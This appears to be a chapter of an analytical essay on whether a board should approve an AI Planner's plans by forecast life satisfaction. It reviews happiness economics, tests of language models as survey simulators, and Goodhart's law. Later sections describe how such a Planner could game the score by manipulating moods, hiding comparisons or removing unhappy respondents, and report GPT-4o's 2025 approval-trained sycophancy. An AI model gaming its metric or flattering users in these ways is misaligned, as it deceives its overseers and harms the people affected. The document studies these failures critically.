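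A test can also miss an effect because the effect is small. On Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates, a country that grew one percentage point faster every year would take 500 or 1,000 years to gain one extra point of satisfaction. But the logarithmic formula predicts a slow rise too. An extra 1% of income each year adds 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 points, or one point in 250 years. If one country grows at 1% a year and another at 3%, the second should gain only about 0.2 points more over 28 years. Unemployment, wars and changes to the questionnaire could easily hide a difference of that size.

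In *The Easterlin Paradox*, a later defence of the paradox, O'Connor (2026) stresses that even the largest estimate from these tests implies that life satisfaction would take 100 years to rise by one point. That is a stronger effect than the formula predicts, so it is an odd figure to use as evidence that growth hardly matters.

Oparina and colleagues found that satisfaction rose with income in poor and middle-income countries between 2009 and 2019. In rich countries, they found no significant relationship between growth in income and growth in satisfaction. O'Connor objects that year-to-year comparisons mostly capture short-run changes. He gives the counterexample of Nigeria, where output per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 but average life satisfaction fell.

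The region in the board's case already averages 7.4 without the plan, so the results for rich countries are the most relevant. Oparina and colleagues agree with Easterlin's defenders that growth hasn't reliably raised satisfaction in those countries. The board therefore shouldn't count on abundance to raise the score, although the evidence is too weak to rule out a gain of 0.3 points per doubling of income.

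### Countries that have moved since 2006

National averages can still change a great deal. Helliwell and colleagues compared answers to the ladder question in 2006–2010 with those in 2023–2025. Of the 136 countries with data for both periods, 79 had significant gains and 41 had significant losses.

The average rose by a point or more in 21 countries, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe. Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina gained the most. The 21 also include China, Mongolia, the Philippines, Togo and Vietnam. The average fell by more than a point in eight countries: Afghanistan, Malawi, Lebanon, Jordan, Venezuela, Botswana, Egypt and Yemen. Most of these are in or near major conflicts.

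By 2025, life satisfaction in Eastern Europe had been rising for about three decades, and Kosovo, Slovenia and Czechia had reached the world's top 20. Easterlin and O'Connor describe the rise as a recovery from the 1990s, but its length and these rankings make it harder to treat the region as a special case. Growth or better government might explain the rise.

By contrast, life satisfaction has mostly fallen in rich Western countries, with fifteen significant falls and four significant rises. The fall is especially large among young people. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average for people under 25 fell by 0.86 points, almost as much as the gap between the region's two forecasts. Over the same period, under-25s became happier in 85 of the 136 countries.

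Young people in some of the world's richest countries became much less satisfied with their lives in less than twenty years. In *World Happiness Report 2026*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) think heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it. A forecasting model that relied on income would have missed the decline.

### Why the answers might stay flat

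Easterlin argues that satisfaction stays flat as incomes rise because people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's. In the simplest version of this explanation, satisfaction depends on a person's income divided by the typical income around her. If everybody's income doubles, the ratio stays the same and so does satisfaction. Easterlin and O'Connor give the example of a lottery, in which a single winner becomes happier but nobody would become happier if everyone won.

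Some direct evidence for this comes from *Does Relative Income Matter?* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2009), which found that other people's incomes reduce the happiness that people in advanced countries get from their own. But comparison doesn't have to cancel the whole gain. If it cancels half, doubling everyone's income would still raise average satisfaction by 0.14 points.

This explanation does not easily account for recessions, when people become less satisfied even though their neighbours are losing money too. Easterlin and O'Connor answer that people in a recession start comparing their income with what they used to earn, because they took on mortgages and other debts when they had more. This is plausible, but the theory is harder to refute if people can change what they compare themselves with when incomes fall.

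In good times, people may also compare their income with what they used to earn. A rise would then please them only until they got used to it. If so, a woman who becomes rich while her neighbours stay poor will eventually lose most of the added satisfaction, whereas she should keep it if all that matters is being richer than they are.

Growth may also bring harms, such as congestion, pollution and weaker social ties, that offset its benefits. In China in the 1990s, unemployment rose and the welfare system shrank while incomes soared. Some economists add that such harms can themselves drive growth, because people work and buy more to make up for what they have lost. If harms are the problem, satisfaction should rise in countries that grow without them. O'Connor cites research by Małgorzata Mikucka and her colleagues that roughly supports this, finding that growth was more likely to go with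 rising satisfaction where inequality wasn't increasing and people continued to trust each other.

Reported satisfaction might stay flat because the scale stops at 10, while incomes can grow without limit. This explanation can't account for much in India, where satisfaction was flat or falling during rapid growth and the average is now about 4.5. It is more plausible in the region, particularly if residents resemble the British interviewees who refused to rate themselves above 8.

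If the scale's upper limit were restricting people's answers, though, more people should be choosing the highest score as incomes rise. Clark, Flèche and Senik (2014) found in *Economic Growth Evens-Out Happiness* that growth had reduced the shares of both "perfectly happy" and "very unhappy" people. A flat average can therefore hide an improvement for the people with the worst lives.

Finally, people may have become more satisfied but also stricter in their ratings. Angus Deaton suggested this may happen with the ladder because the best life people think possible improves as living standards rise.

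### Re-estimating the American trend from memories

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, tried to estimate how satisfied Americans would have said they were if they had never changed how they used the scale. They used ladder answers from 1959, when Hadley Cantril ran the original interviews, to 2008, along with people's recollections of where they had stood on the ladder.

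Prati and Senik's idea is the same as in Kaiser's work on remembered satisfaction. If Americans average 6.5 in both 1960 and 1970, but in 1970 rate their lives ten years earlier at 5.5, their satisfaction may have risen by a point even though the averages did not change. Kaiser's correction used only whether people felt more or less satisfied than before, whereas Prati and Senik used numerical ratings, so they could estimate how large the shift was.

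After this correction and an allowance for errors of memory, Prati and Senik find that American satisfaction rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, so on their account the American paradox disappears. How closely satisfaction followed output per person depended on their assumptions about how people rescale.

The correction also lowers some figures. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but the corrected figures show a large drop. This should worry the board more than the American result, because it suggests that average reported satisfaction can stay steady through a disaster.

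However, the correction relies on what people remember. In earlier work, Prati and Senik (2022) found that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives have improved. Easterlin's explanation was that people trying to recall their past satisfaction think instead about their circumstances at the time. Americans who remembered a smaller house and an older car might then have assumed that they had been less satisfied.

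Prati and Senik found that major life events explain their corrected scores better than they explain ordinary scores, and take this as support for the method. But Easterlin's explanation predicts the same result. If people infer their past satisfaction from events, scores based on their memories will follow events more closely.

Prati and Senik accept that their evidence can't show whether Americans became more satisfied and stricter in their ratings, or just harder to satisfy. They call the two possibilities observationally equivalent and say that no study has definitively separated them. Their corrected trend therefore shows how satisfaction changed if people rescaled, but not how much they rescaled.

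### Income and everyday feelings

Asking people how they felt during the day might help, since their answers depend less on their idea of the best possible life. Kahneman and Deaton compared the two kinds of measure in 2010 using more than 450,000 answers from Americans. Life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, but reports of the previous day's feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

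In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported a different result. He used a phone app to ask about 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million reports. Both their feelings and their life satisfaction kept improving with the logarithm of income, well past $75,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and published the results in 2023. Both men had been partly right. Among the least happy fifth of people, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, while happier people's feelings kept improving as income rose.

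The 2010 survey had missed this because it asked yes-or-no questions about feelings, and most people already gave the happy answers. It could detect misery but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so the benefits of money appeared to have a limit.

All three studies compared people with different incomes, so they don't show what happens when everyone becomes richer. Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. In Helliwell and colleagues' model, doubling a country's output per person is associated with a gain of about 0.2 points on the ladder, with health, social support and several other conditions held constant. It shows no significant relationship between output and how often people felt good or bad the day before.

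One possible reason is that the ladder makes people think about money. O'Connor cites evidence that the ladder may be more sensitive to power and wealth than the usual life satisfaction question. The board could therefore get a higher forecast for an abundance plan just by choosing the ladder.

### A plan that promises abundance

Suppose the Planner offers to make every household in the region ten times richer over thirty years. A forecasting model trained only on how rich and poor people answer today would add 0.4 × ln(10) = 0.92 to the current average of 7.4 and predict 8.3. A model trained on the history of rich countries would predict a figure much closer to 7.4. The choice between the two models could decide whether the board approves the plan.

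Suppose the board approves the plan, and in year thirty the average is still 7.4. The board can't tell from the average alone whether the plan did people no good or made them more satisfied while also raising their standards. Each explanation has other consequences that the board could look for.

| Why the average is still 7.4 | Are residents more satisfied? | What the board could look for |
|---|---|---|
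| Their neighbours became richer too | No | Lasting gains for people who become richer alone, but not for people whose whole town does |
| They got used to the money | Only at first | A rise in satisfaction and daily mood that fades in the same people |
| Growth did harm | No | Higher satisfaction in towns that avoided the harm |
| They ran out of numbers | Possibly | Many answers at the top, and gains only among people who started lower |
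| They became stricter in their ratings | Yes | Better daily moods, and stricter ratings of the same vignettes than people outside the region give |

The board could collect much of this evidence by introducing the plan in stages. It could draw lots to pick some towns where every household receives the new income early and others where only a few do. If satisfaction rose and stayed higher among those few households but not in the towns where everyone received the income, comparison with neighbours would be the likely reason.

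This still wouldn't settle everything, because someone surrounded by rich neighbours may also rate her life more strictly without being less satisfied. The board would need diaries of daily feelings too. The U-index, the share of time that is unpleasant, would be useful because it wouldn't change if a resident became stricter about all her feelings. If it fell while the ladder score stayed at 7.4, residents' lives would probably have improved. If it didn't fall, the board would learn less, because a person can become more satisfied with her life without having better moods.

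The board should also check measures that don't depend on anyone's rating. *Measuring Societal Progress* (O'Connor, 2024) treats subjective wellbeing as the most important sign of progress but calls for a few other measures beside it. Length of life is an obvious one. If abundance lets residents live to 90 instead of 80 and they rate every year 7.4, the average rating stays the same, even though each resident has gained ten satisfying years.

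Most of this evidence would take years to collect, and the board could get it only by carrying out part of the plan, so it will have only the forecast when it first has to decide.

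## Forecasting survey answers for a future nobody has lived in

Researchers have recently tested how well AI systems predict what people alive today say about their lives. The results give the board some idea of how much to trust its forecast of 8.3.

### What a forecast has to get right

A forecaster has to predict the conditions that the plan would bring about, who would be living in them, and how those people would answer. If we sort residents into groups, such as young parents or retired widowers, the forecast average is

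S = w_1 × a_1(c) + w_2 × a_2(c) + …

Here c stands for the conditions, w_1 is the first group's share of the population, and a_1(c) is the average answer its members would give under those conditions.

An error in any of these changes the score. The machines might take over the work more slowly than expected, or people who dislike the AI companions might move away. Suppose those people make up 15% of residents and would have answered 5, while everyone else answers 8.3. Their departure raises the average from 7.8 to 8.3 without making anyone who stays more satisfied.

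In most tests so far, researchers give a model the circumstances of real people and ask it to predict their survey answers. The region's forecaster would have to predict the circumstances too, so it would probably do worse than the models in these tests.

### Predicting the answers of 64,000 people

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They described 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries to the models, using 46 survey items, including age, income, health, religion, trust in institutions and how free the person felt. Each model then predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, without seeing anyone's actual rating. For comparison, the researchers fitted regressions to the ratings of 80% of the people and used these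 to predict the other 20%.

The regressions were off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 at best and 1.80 at worst. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average, but many of the models' errors went in the same direction for whole groups of people. The models gave too much weight to education, unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and to how free people felt. Their errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or below.

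The models had particular trouble with differences between countries. With personal circumstances held constant, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models put most countries within half a point of the United States, although their input included each person's country. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and most of the shortfall in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Their errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use, which presumably supply less of the text that models learn from. There are no first-hand accounts of life in the region under the plan for models to learn from.

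These were small models, and the regressions had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same survey. The board couldn't fit a regression this way because it has no answers from the region's future.

### Newer models and the least satisfied people

Powdthavee (2026), one of the co-authors, later repeated the exercise in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new study used the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Among these people, average satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step scale of household income. The models' predictions were fairly close, at 0.24 to 0.28 points.

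The models did much worse at predicting how widely people's answers differ. Within an income group, people's answers had a standard deviation of 2.17 points on average, compared with 0.86 to 1.64 for the models' predictions, so the predicted spread was 24% to 60% too narrow. The models largely reproduced which groups' answers vary most. Poorer people's ratings differ more from each other than richer people's do, and this was true of all six models' predictions.

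When a model gives one best guess per person, some narrowing of the spread of answers is hard to avoid. If two people have identical profiles and one answers 3 and the other 9, the best guess for both is 6. Powdthavee found that regressions narrow the spread too.

An approver who cares about the worst off could be badly misled even if the forecast average of 8.3 is exactly right. If residents' answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.17, about 4% of the region's two million residents, or 80,000 people, would answer 4 or below. With a standard deviation of 0.86, about ten people would. These figures are rough because real answers can't go above 10 and usually trail off toward the bottom.

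The newer models broadly identified which income groups had the most very low ratings, but often got the number of such ratings wrong. The board could use a forecast like this to decide where to look for miserable residents, but not to conclude that there would be few of them.

Researchers can widen the spread of simulated answers by adding random variation, but this makes the simulated people inconsistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) examined such remedies using a survey that questioned people twice, ten days apart. The simulated people's opinions changed about twice as much as real people's did. A board that used these simulations to predict satisfaction over thirty years could easily mistake noise for a real change in satisfaction.

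### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

The approval rule uses only an average, so it might not matter if a model is poor at predicting individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured accuracy on averages and accuracy on individuals separately in four public datasets. The largest dataset has over 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments, although the main analysis uses only 55,751 of those participants. The researchers split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average is 60 out of 100 and a woman answers 75, her deviation is 15.

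In one dataset, with 133 questions, the correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers was 0.77. But across the four datasets, the models' predictions explained only about 2% to 11% of the variation in how people deviated from the average answer. In every dataset, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's predictions for each person.

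Random answering only partly explained this. In a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the model recovered about 10%.

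Even the averages weren't very accurate by the board's standards. On the 133 questions, the model's average typically missed the human average by 8.6 points out of 100. That is 0.86 points on a 0-to-10 scale, almost the whole gap between the region's two forecasts. The error would cancel out if it were the same with and without the plan, but the board has no reason to assume it is.

Further training on human answers (fine-tuning) didn't solve the problem. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in other studies. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where a model filled in missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked before. According to *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), better predictions for individuals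 don't guarantee a better picture of the population.

### Describing people and predicting the effect of a change

The board most needs to know how much difference the plan would make, which is 8.3 − 7.4 = 0.9 points according to the forecasts. A model can describe people accurately and still get such differences wrong. Suppose lonely people are currently the most likely to use AI companions. A model that has learned this will correctly predict that people with companions give lower ratings, but it would be a mistake to infer that giving everyone a companion would lower their ratings.

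In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared the two abilities using an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experimenters had randomly assigned people to one of eleven interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, or to none. Three small language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and performance on a task that led to trees being planted. Li and Ji compared the models' predictions with those of two regressions. The table shows the average errors in points out of 100.

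| | Error in people's answers | Error in the effects of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors about effects were about twice as large.

Li and Ji also looked for the best way to prompt the models, using only answers from people who had received no intervention, as a forecaster who didn't yet know any effects would have to do. The prompt that produced the closest match to these answers included examples of how similar people had answered, but it made the estimates of effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt, which told the model to reason through people's values and beliefs first, improved the estimates in eight of nine. A forecaster who chose prompts by how closely the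 predictions matched people's answers wouldn't consistently have chosen it.

The models erred partly because they tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 to 0.75 in one model's predictions, depending on the prompt. A model might make a similar mistake about the region by linking residents' satisfaction too closely to their wealth, health and education.

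Other research is more encouraging. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Many of the experiments were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their results. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

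However, that correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were three times too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of effects. A board that only wanted to rank plans might not mind if the model exaggerated all effects equally. But survey experiments typically measure how people respond to something they have just read, not how they respond to thirty years of living differently.

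### Choosing between whole lives

Language models seem to have learned a good deal about which lives people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any of the human results, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from their paper.

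Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a given person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered directly, and 68% when it reasoned first. So the model's answer predicts a random American's choice better than another American's choice does. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's real preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. When it answered directly, it also valued a longer life and an easier job, relative to income, within 50% of what people's choices implied.

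These results are strong evidence that language models know something about what people value. But the model was predicting which lives people would choose after reading about them, so it would reproduce people's mistakes about how they would feel in unfamiliar circumstances. Every character in the stories had died between 2000 and 2019, so the choices were between kinds of life that people already knew. The model also captured what most people prefer, and giving it information about the person choosing didn't meaningfully improve its predictions.

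### Outside the range of all the data

Every model in these tests was trained on data from people who lived in a world where most adults worked and people made friends without an AI system arranging it. If a plan changes either of these, a forecaster has to extrapolate to conditions nobody has observed.

Suppose people today spend between zero and two hours a day with AI companions. Two forecasting models relate life satisfaction to the number of hours, h:

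Model A: 7.4 + 0.1h

Model B: 7.4 + 0.15h − 0.025h²

Up to two hours a day, the models' predictions never differ by more than 0.025 points, so a forecaster could hardly distinguish them using ordinary survey data. At nine hours a day, model A predicts 8.3 and model B predicts 6.7. The board's decision would depend on which model the forecaster happened to use.

A language model might rely on the wording of the question instead of a formula. In an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this using living conditions that nobody has experienced. They gave four models fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. Then they asked about people whose descriptions fell between these two, such as someone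 who keeps an ancient dragon as a pet, which none of the papers mentioned. Claude's predictions hardly changed. In the other three models, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from one description to the other, and the pattern reversed when the fake papers claimed the opposite.

A model asked about the region might likewise base its forecast on whether "AI companion" is closer in meaning to "close friend" or to "screen time". Claude's predictions for some African countries were too high, and the researchers partly corrected them by telling it that satisfaction there is typically lower than elsewhere. This hint also changed its predictions for countries the hint didn't cover. Nobody knows what hint to give for the region.

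New institutions can also change how a model's inputs relate to life satisfaction. A model that subtracts the usual amount for unemployment could greatly underestimate satisfaction in a region where hardly anyone has a job, and one that ignores unemployment could greatly overestimate it. If another plan changed people's bodies so that they felt no pain or lived to 150, no existing survey could show how a healthy 120-year-old would rate her life. People who grow up under the plan might also judge their lives by standards that nobody holds today.

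I can't rule out that a more capable AI system could work all this out from psychology and history better than any human expert. But the board would still have to tell a good forecaster from a merely convincing one, and it couldn't check the forecast for year thirty until year thirty. Even then, it would learn only what residents say under the plan, and could never observe whether they would have answered 7.4 without it, as predicted.

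The board could test a forecaster on the past, for example by training a model only on material from before 1989 and asking it to predict satisfaction in Eastern Europe over the next thirty years. This would show how large its errors tend to be when a society changes greatly. But Eastern Europeans in 2019 still had jobs and had grown up without AI companions, so the errors for the board's own region could be much larger. If the board picked the highest of many forecasts, it would also tend to pick one that was too high.

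When there are no comparable experiments or pilots, Li and Ji suggest checking whether simulated answers change sensibly when the description of the intervention changes. For example, a forecast that rose when the board removed the clinics from a plan would be suspect. Li and Ji add that passing such a test doesn't show that the estimated effects are accurate.

### What a short trial could show

Suppose the board picks some towns at random, introduces the plan there for two years, and then surveys 2,000 people in those towns and 2,000 elsewhere. A gain of 0.9 points would be easy to detect if answers have a standard deviation of two points, because chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only about 0.06 points, or somewhat more if people in the same town tend to answer alike.

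The trial could also test the forecaster, as long as the forecaster had to predict the result beforehand. If it predicted a gain of 0.9 and the measured gain was 0.2, the board would have good reason to distrust its forecast for year thirty.

The board would learn less from a correct prediction. Two years may be too short for people to get used to the changes, and residents who know that the trial will end have reason to keep up their skills and old friendships. They can still visit towns where people go to work, and they remember working. A forecaster who predicts their answers correctly could still be wrong about people who have never known another way of life.

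Longer trials would help us predict how people's answers change as they adapt to the plan, but would hardly help us predict the effect of growing up under it. A child born on the first day of a two-year trial would be two when it ended, far too young to answer a survey. Even if the whole region adopted the thirty-year plan today, the first people born under it would not turn forty until ten years after it ended.

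## What happens when plans are chosen for the answers they produce

So far the board has mostly judged one plan at a time. A capable Planner could draft thousands, forecast a score for each and submit only the one with the highest forecast. That plan may score well for reasons other than giving people good lives, even if the survey works well on the lives people lead today.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. A measure that has tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people target it. If a school pays teachers for exam results, some will teach only what the exam covers, and results can rise while pupils learn less.

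### What the ratings underweight

*National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, by the economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball, applies the law to life satisfaction. People care about many things, and their satisfaction ratings reflect each of these to some degree. If the ratings give something less weight than people do, a government that tries to maximise the ratings will spend too little on it. Benjamin and his co-authors suggest that education, foreign aid and income support could get too little funding, because ratings may underweight the future, the welfare of foreigners and the things money buys. This could happen even to a well-meaning government, because aiming for satisfaction on a limited budget means looking for whatever raises satisfaction relative to everything else.

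Suppose the region spends money on pleasant services for today's residents and on schooling whose benefits come decades later. Residents value a unit of each equally, but a unit of services raises the average rating by 0.1 and a unit of schooling raises it by only 0.02. As long as the region grows richer and spends more on both, the rating rises whenever residents get more of what they value, so statistically it looks like an excellent measure. Then the Planner proposes to cut 15 units of schooling and add 5 units of services. The rating rises by 5 × 0.1 − 15 × 0.02 = 0.2 points, although residents lose three times as much as they gain.

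It is unclear whether real ratings are skewed like this. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked people about hypothetical choices. People were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied, so they seemed to want the money for other reasons too.

Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016), by contrast, asked people to rate their wellbeing and then say whether they could think of any feasible change in their lives that would raise the rating. Someone who also cares about other things should easily think of one, since she could give up some of those things for more satisfaction. The answers suggested that close to 90% of people were trying to maximise their wellbeing, and that life satisfaction matched what they were maximising better than the ladder or felt happiness did.

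This is evidence against a large skew in how people weigh things within their own lives, though some people may just have failed to think of a change. People's own choices also rarely involve trading their satisfaction against a school system or the welfare of foreigners, whereas a plan for two million people could make such trades many times.

A broader measure would help, although it can also get the weights wrong. Benjamin is testing alternatives with government agencies in New Zealand and Israel, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*. He and his co-authors say that to guarantee that targeting a single question won't backfire, a government must be sure that the answers can't go up while overall wellbeing goes down.

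### The best of a thousand plans

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways in which people can push a metric too far. One of them needs only random error. Write a plan's score, compared with that of the average plan, as

score = v + e

Here v is how much better the plan really is, and e is everything else that affects the forecast, such as a mistake in the model or a change in how residents use the scale. Suppose v and e are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores, v + e, then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. Among 1,000 plans, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan looks 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 better than the average plan. Since v and e vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, so the winning plan is really only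 2.3 better.

If the errors vary more than the plans do, less of the apparent gain is real. The real share is

(variance of v) / (variance of v + variance of e)

When the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of v, the real share of the apparent gain is 1 / (1 + 4), so four-fifths of the gain is error. The table gives the results in standard deviations of v.

| Plans compared | Spread of the errors | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by |
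|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Same as v | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Same as v | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Same as v | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Twice as wide | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The region's forecast could easily have come about this way. Suppose the Planner drafts 1,000 plans that would leave residents at 7.4 on average, and that the plans' real values and the forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest forecast will then be about 8.3, but that plan would actually leave residents at only about 7.9.

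The score is still useful for choosing between plans. In every row of the table, the winner is better than the average plan, and comparing more plans still helps. A board that knew how large the errors tend to be could also discount the forecast. To get a real average of 8 in this example, it would have to set the level at 8.6.

The outcome is much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not nearly as rare as on a bell curve. Forecasts for very strange plans might well have such errors. Suppose one forecast in 100 is too high by at least 10, one in 10,000 by at least 100, and so on, again in standard deviations of v. Among 1,000 plans, the most overrated will typically be too high by 30 or more, while the best plan's true value is only about 3.2 above average, so the board nearly always picks the most overrated one. Because the errors are unrelated to quality,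 that plan is on average only about 0.1 better than one picked at random. With a million plans, the largest error is around 1,000 and the expected real gain is close to zero, so the board would do worse by searching more.

Ratings stop at 10, so no forecast can be too high by hundreds of points, but a plan with a high forecast can still do any amount of harm. If fifty plans all have forecasts of 9.9, the board can't tell from the scores which of them would be disasters.

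### Four ways to raise the average

Later surveys would at least reveal a wrong forecast. But there are also four ways a plan can reach 8.3 as predicted.

The AI can raise the score by improving people's lives, for instance with better clinics, less pain and fewer lonely evenings. The board hopes for this, but it is slow and expensive, and residents will get used to some of the gains. The score gives no reason to choose it over a cheaper way of getting the same number.

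The plan can lower the standard residents judge their lives against. AI companions that seldom mention other ways to live would do this, as would a news service that covers only places where things are going badly. Comparisons with richer people reduce satisfaction, so keeping those people out of sight should raise it. Some changes of this kind are good for people. A teenager who stops comparing herself with film stars may really be happier, and the board shouldn't reject a plan for having that effect. But her score would also go up if she had only learned to expect less.

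The plan can also change people's moods or minds directly. A crude version would be a companion that recalls happy memories with each resident on the morning of the survey, lifting their mood until the evening. A more thorough version, perhaps a drug or an implant, would make residents lastingly and sincerely content with almost anything, including conditions they would now do a lot to escape. But treating depression also changes people's minds directly, and it may be one of the best things a plan could do. The board therefore can't just ban the method, and has to ask whether a resident's contentment would still depend on how her life is going. If she would answer 9 even when bereaved or badly treated, her answer is no longer evidence about her life.

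Finally, the plan can change who answers. Take ten people, eight of whom rate their lives 8 and two of whom rate them 2. Their average is

(8 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 6.8

If the two unhappy people leave, die or stop answering, the average rises to 8. Nobody's life has improved, but the 1.2-point gain is larger than the 0.9 points the Planner predicts for the region.

A plan could keep dissatisfied people out of the survey results without violence. It could include generous grants for them to move away, or a questionnaire so tedious that anyone having a bad week gives up. It could also move unhappy people into care homes or prisons, whose residents the UK survey leaves out.

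Adding up the ratings instead of averaging them would remove this incentive, since losing the two people lowers the total from 68 to 64. But bringing in ten people who rate their lives 1 would then raise the total by 10, even if all of them were miserable.

A better method would be to list all residents before the plan starts and survey them wherever they end up. The board would also have to decide in advance how to count people who die. If it counts a death as 0, the deaths of the two unhappy people would lower the average from 6.8 to 6.4. That treats a life at 2 as better than no life, which is right only if the neutral point lies below 2. Following the original residents also doesn't account for people born later. Since ratings depend heavily on temperament, a plan that led parents to select embryos for cheerfulness could raise the next generation's average without improving anyone's circumstances.

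### What people dare to say

An unhappy resident can also stay in the survey and give a false answer because she is afraid. Political scientists test for this kind of fear with list experiments. They show a random half of respondents a few harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.6, researchers can estimate that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, without learning what any particular person thinks.

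Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments in China and published the results in 2024. When they asked people directly, more than 90% expressed support for the Communist Party, but in the list experiments the figure was between 50% and 70%. Timothy Frye and his colleagues used the same method in Russia in early 2015 and found much less concealment. They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. So fear can greatly inflate people's answers, but a survey in an authoritarian country isn't necessarily worthless.

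Both studies asked about support for rulers. In most places, people don't get into trouble for saying they are unhappy with their lives, so answers about life satisfaction are probably more honest. The approval rule would change that, because whether the plan went ahead or continued would depend on the average answer. A resident who lives on the plan's income might worry about what would happen if the average fell. If she gives her answer to the AI companion that also handles her medical advice, she might add a point or two to be safe.

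People who aren't afraid would also have reasons to misreport. Once survey results determine whether a plan continues, residents can use their answers as votes, and voters have no obligation to describe their lives accurately. A resident who rates her life 7 but wants the plan to end could answer 0, and a neighbour who wants it to continue could answer 10. Secret answers and independent interviewers would protect frightened residents, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of misreporting.

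### What optimising for approval has done to chatbots

Nobody seems to have chosen a social plan for the life satisfaction people were predicted to report under it, but AI companies have trained chatbots on their users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

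OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

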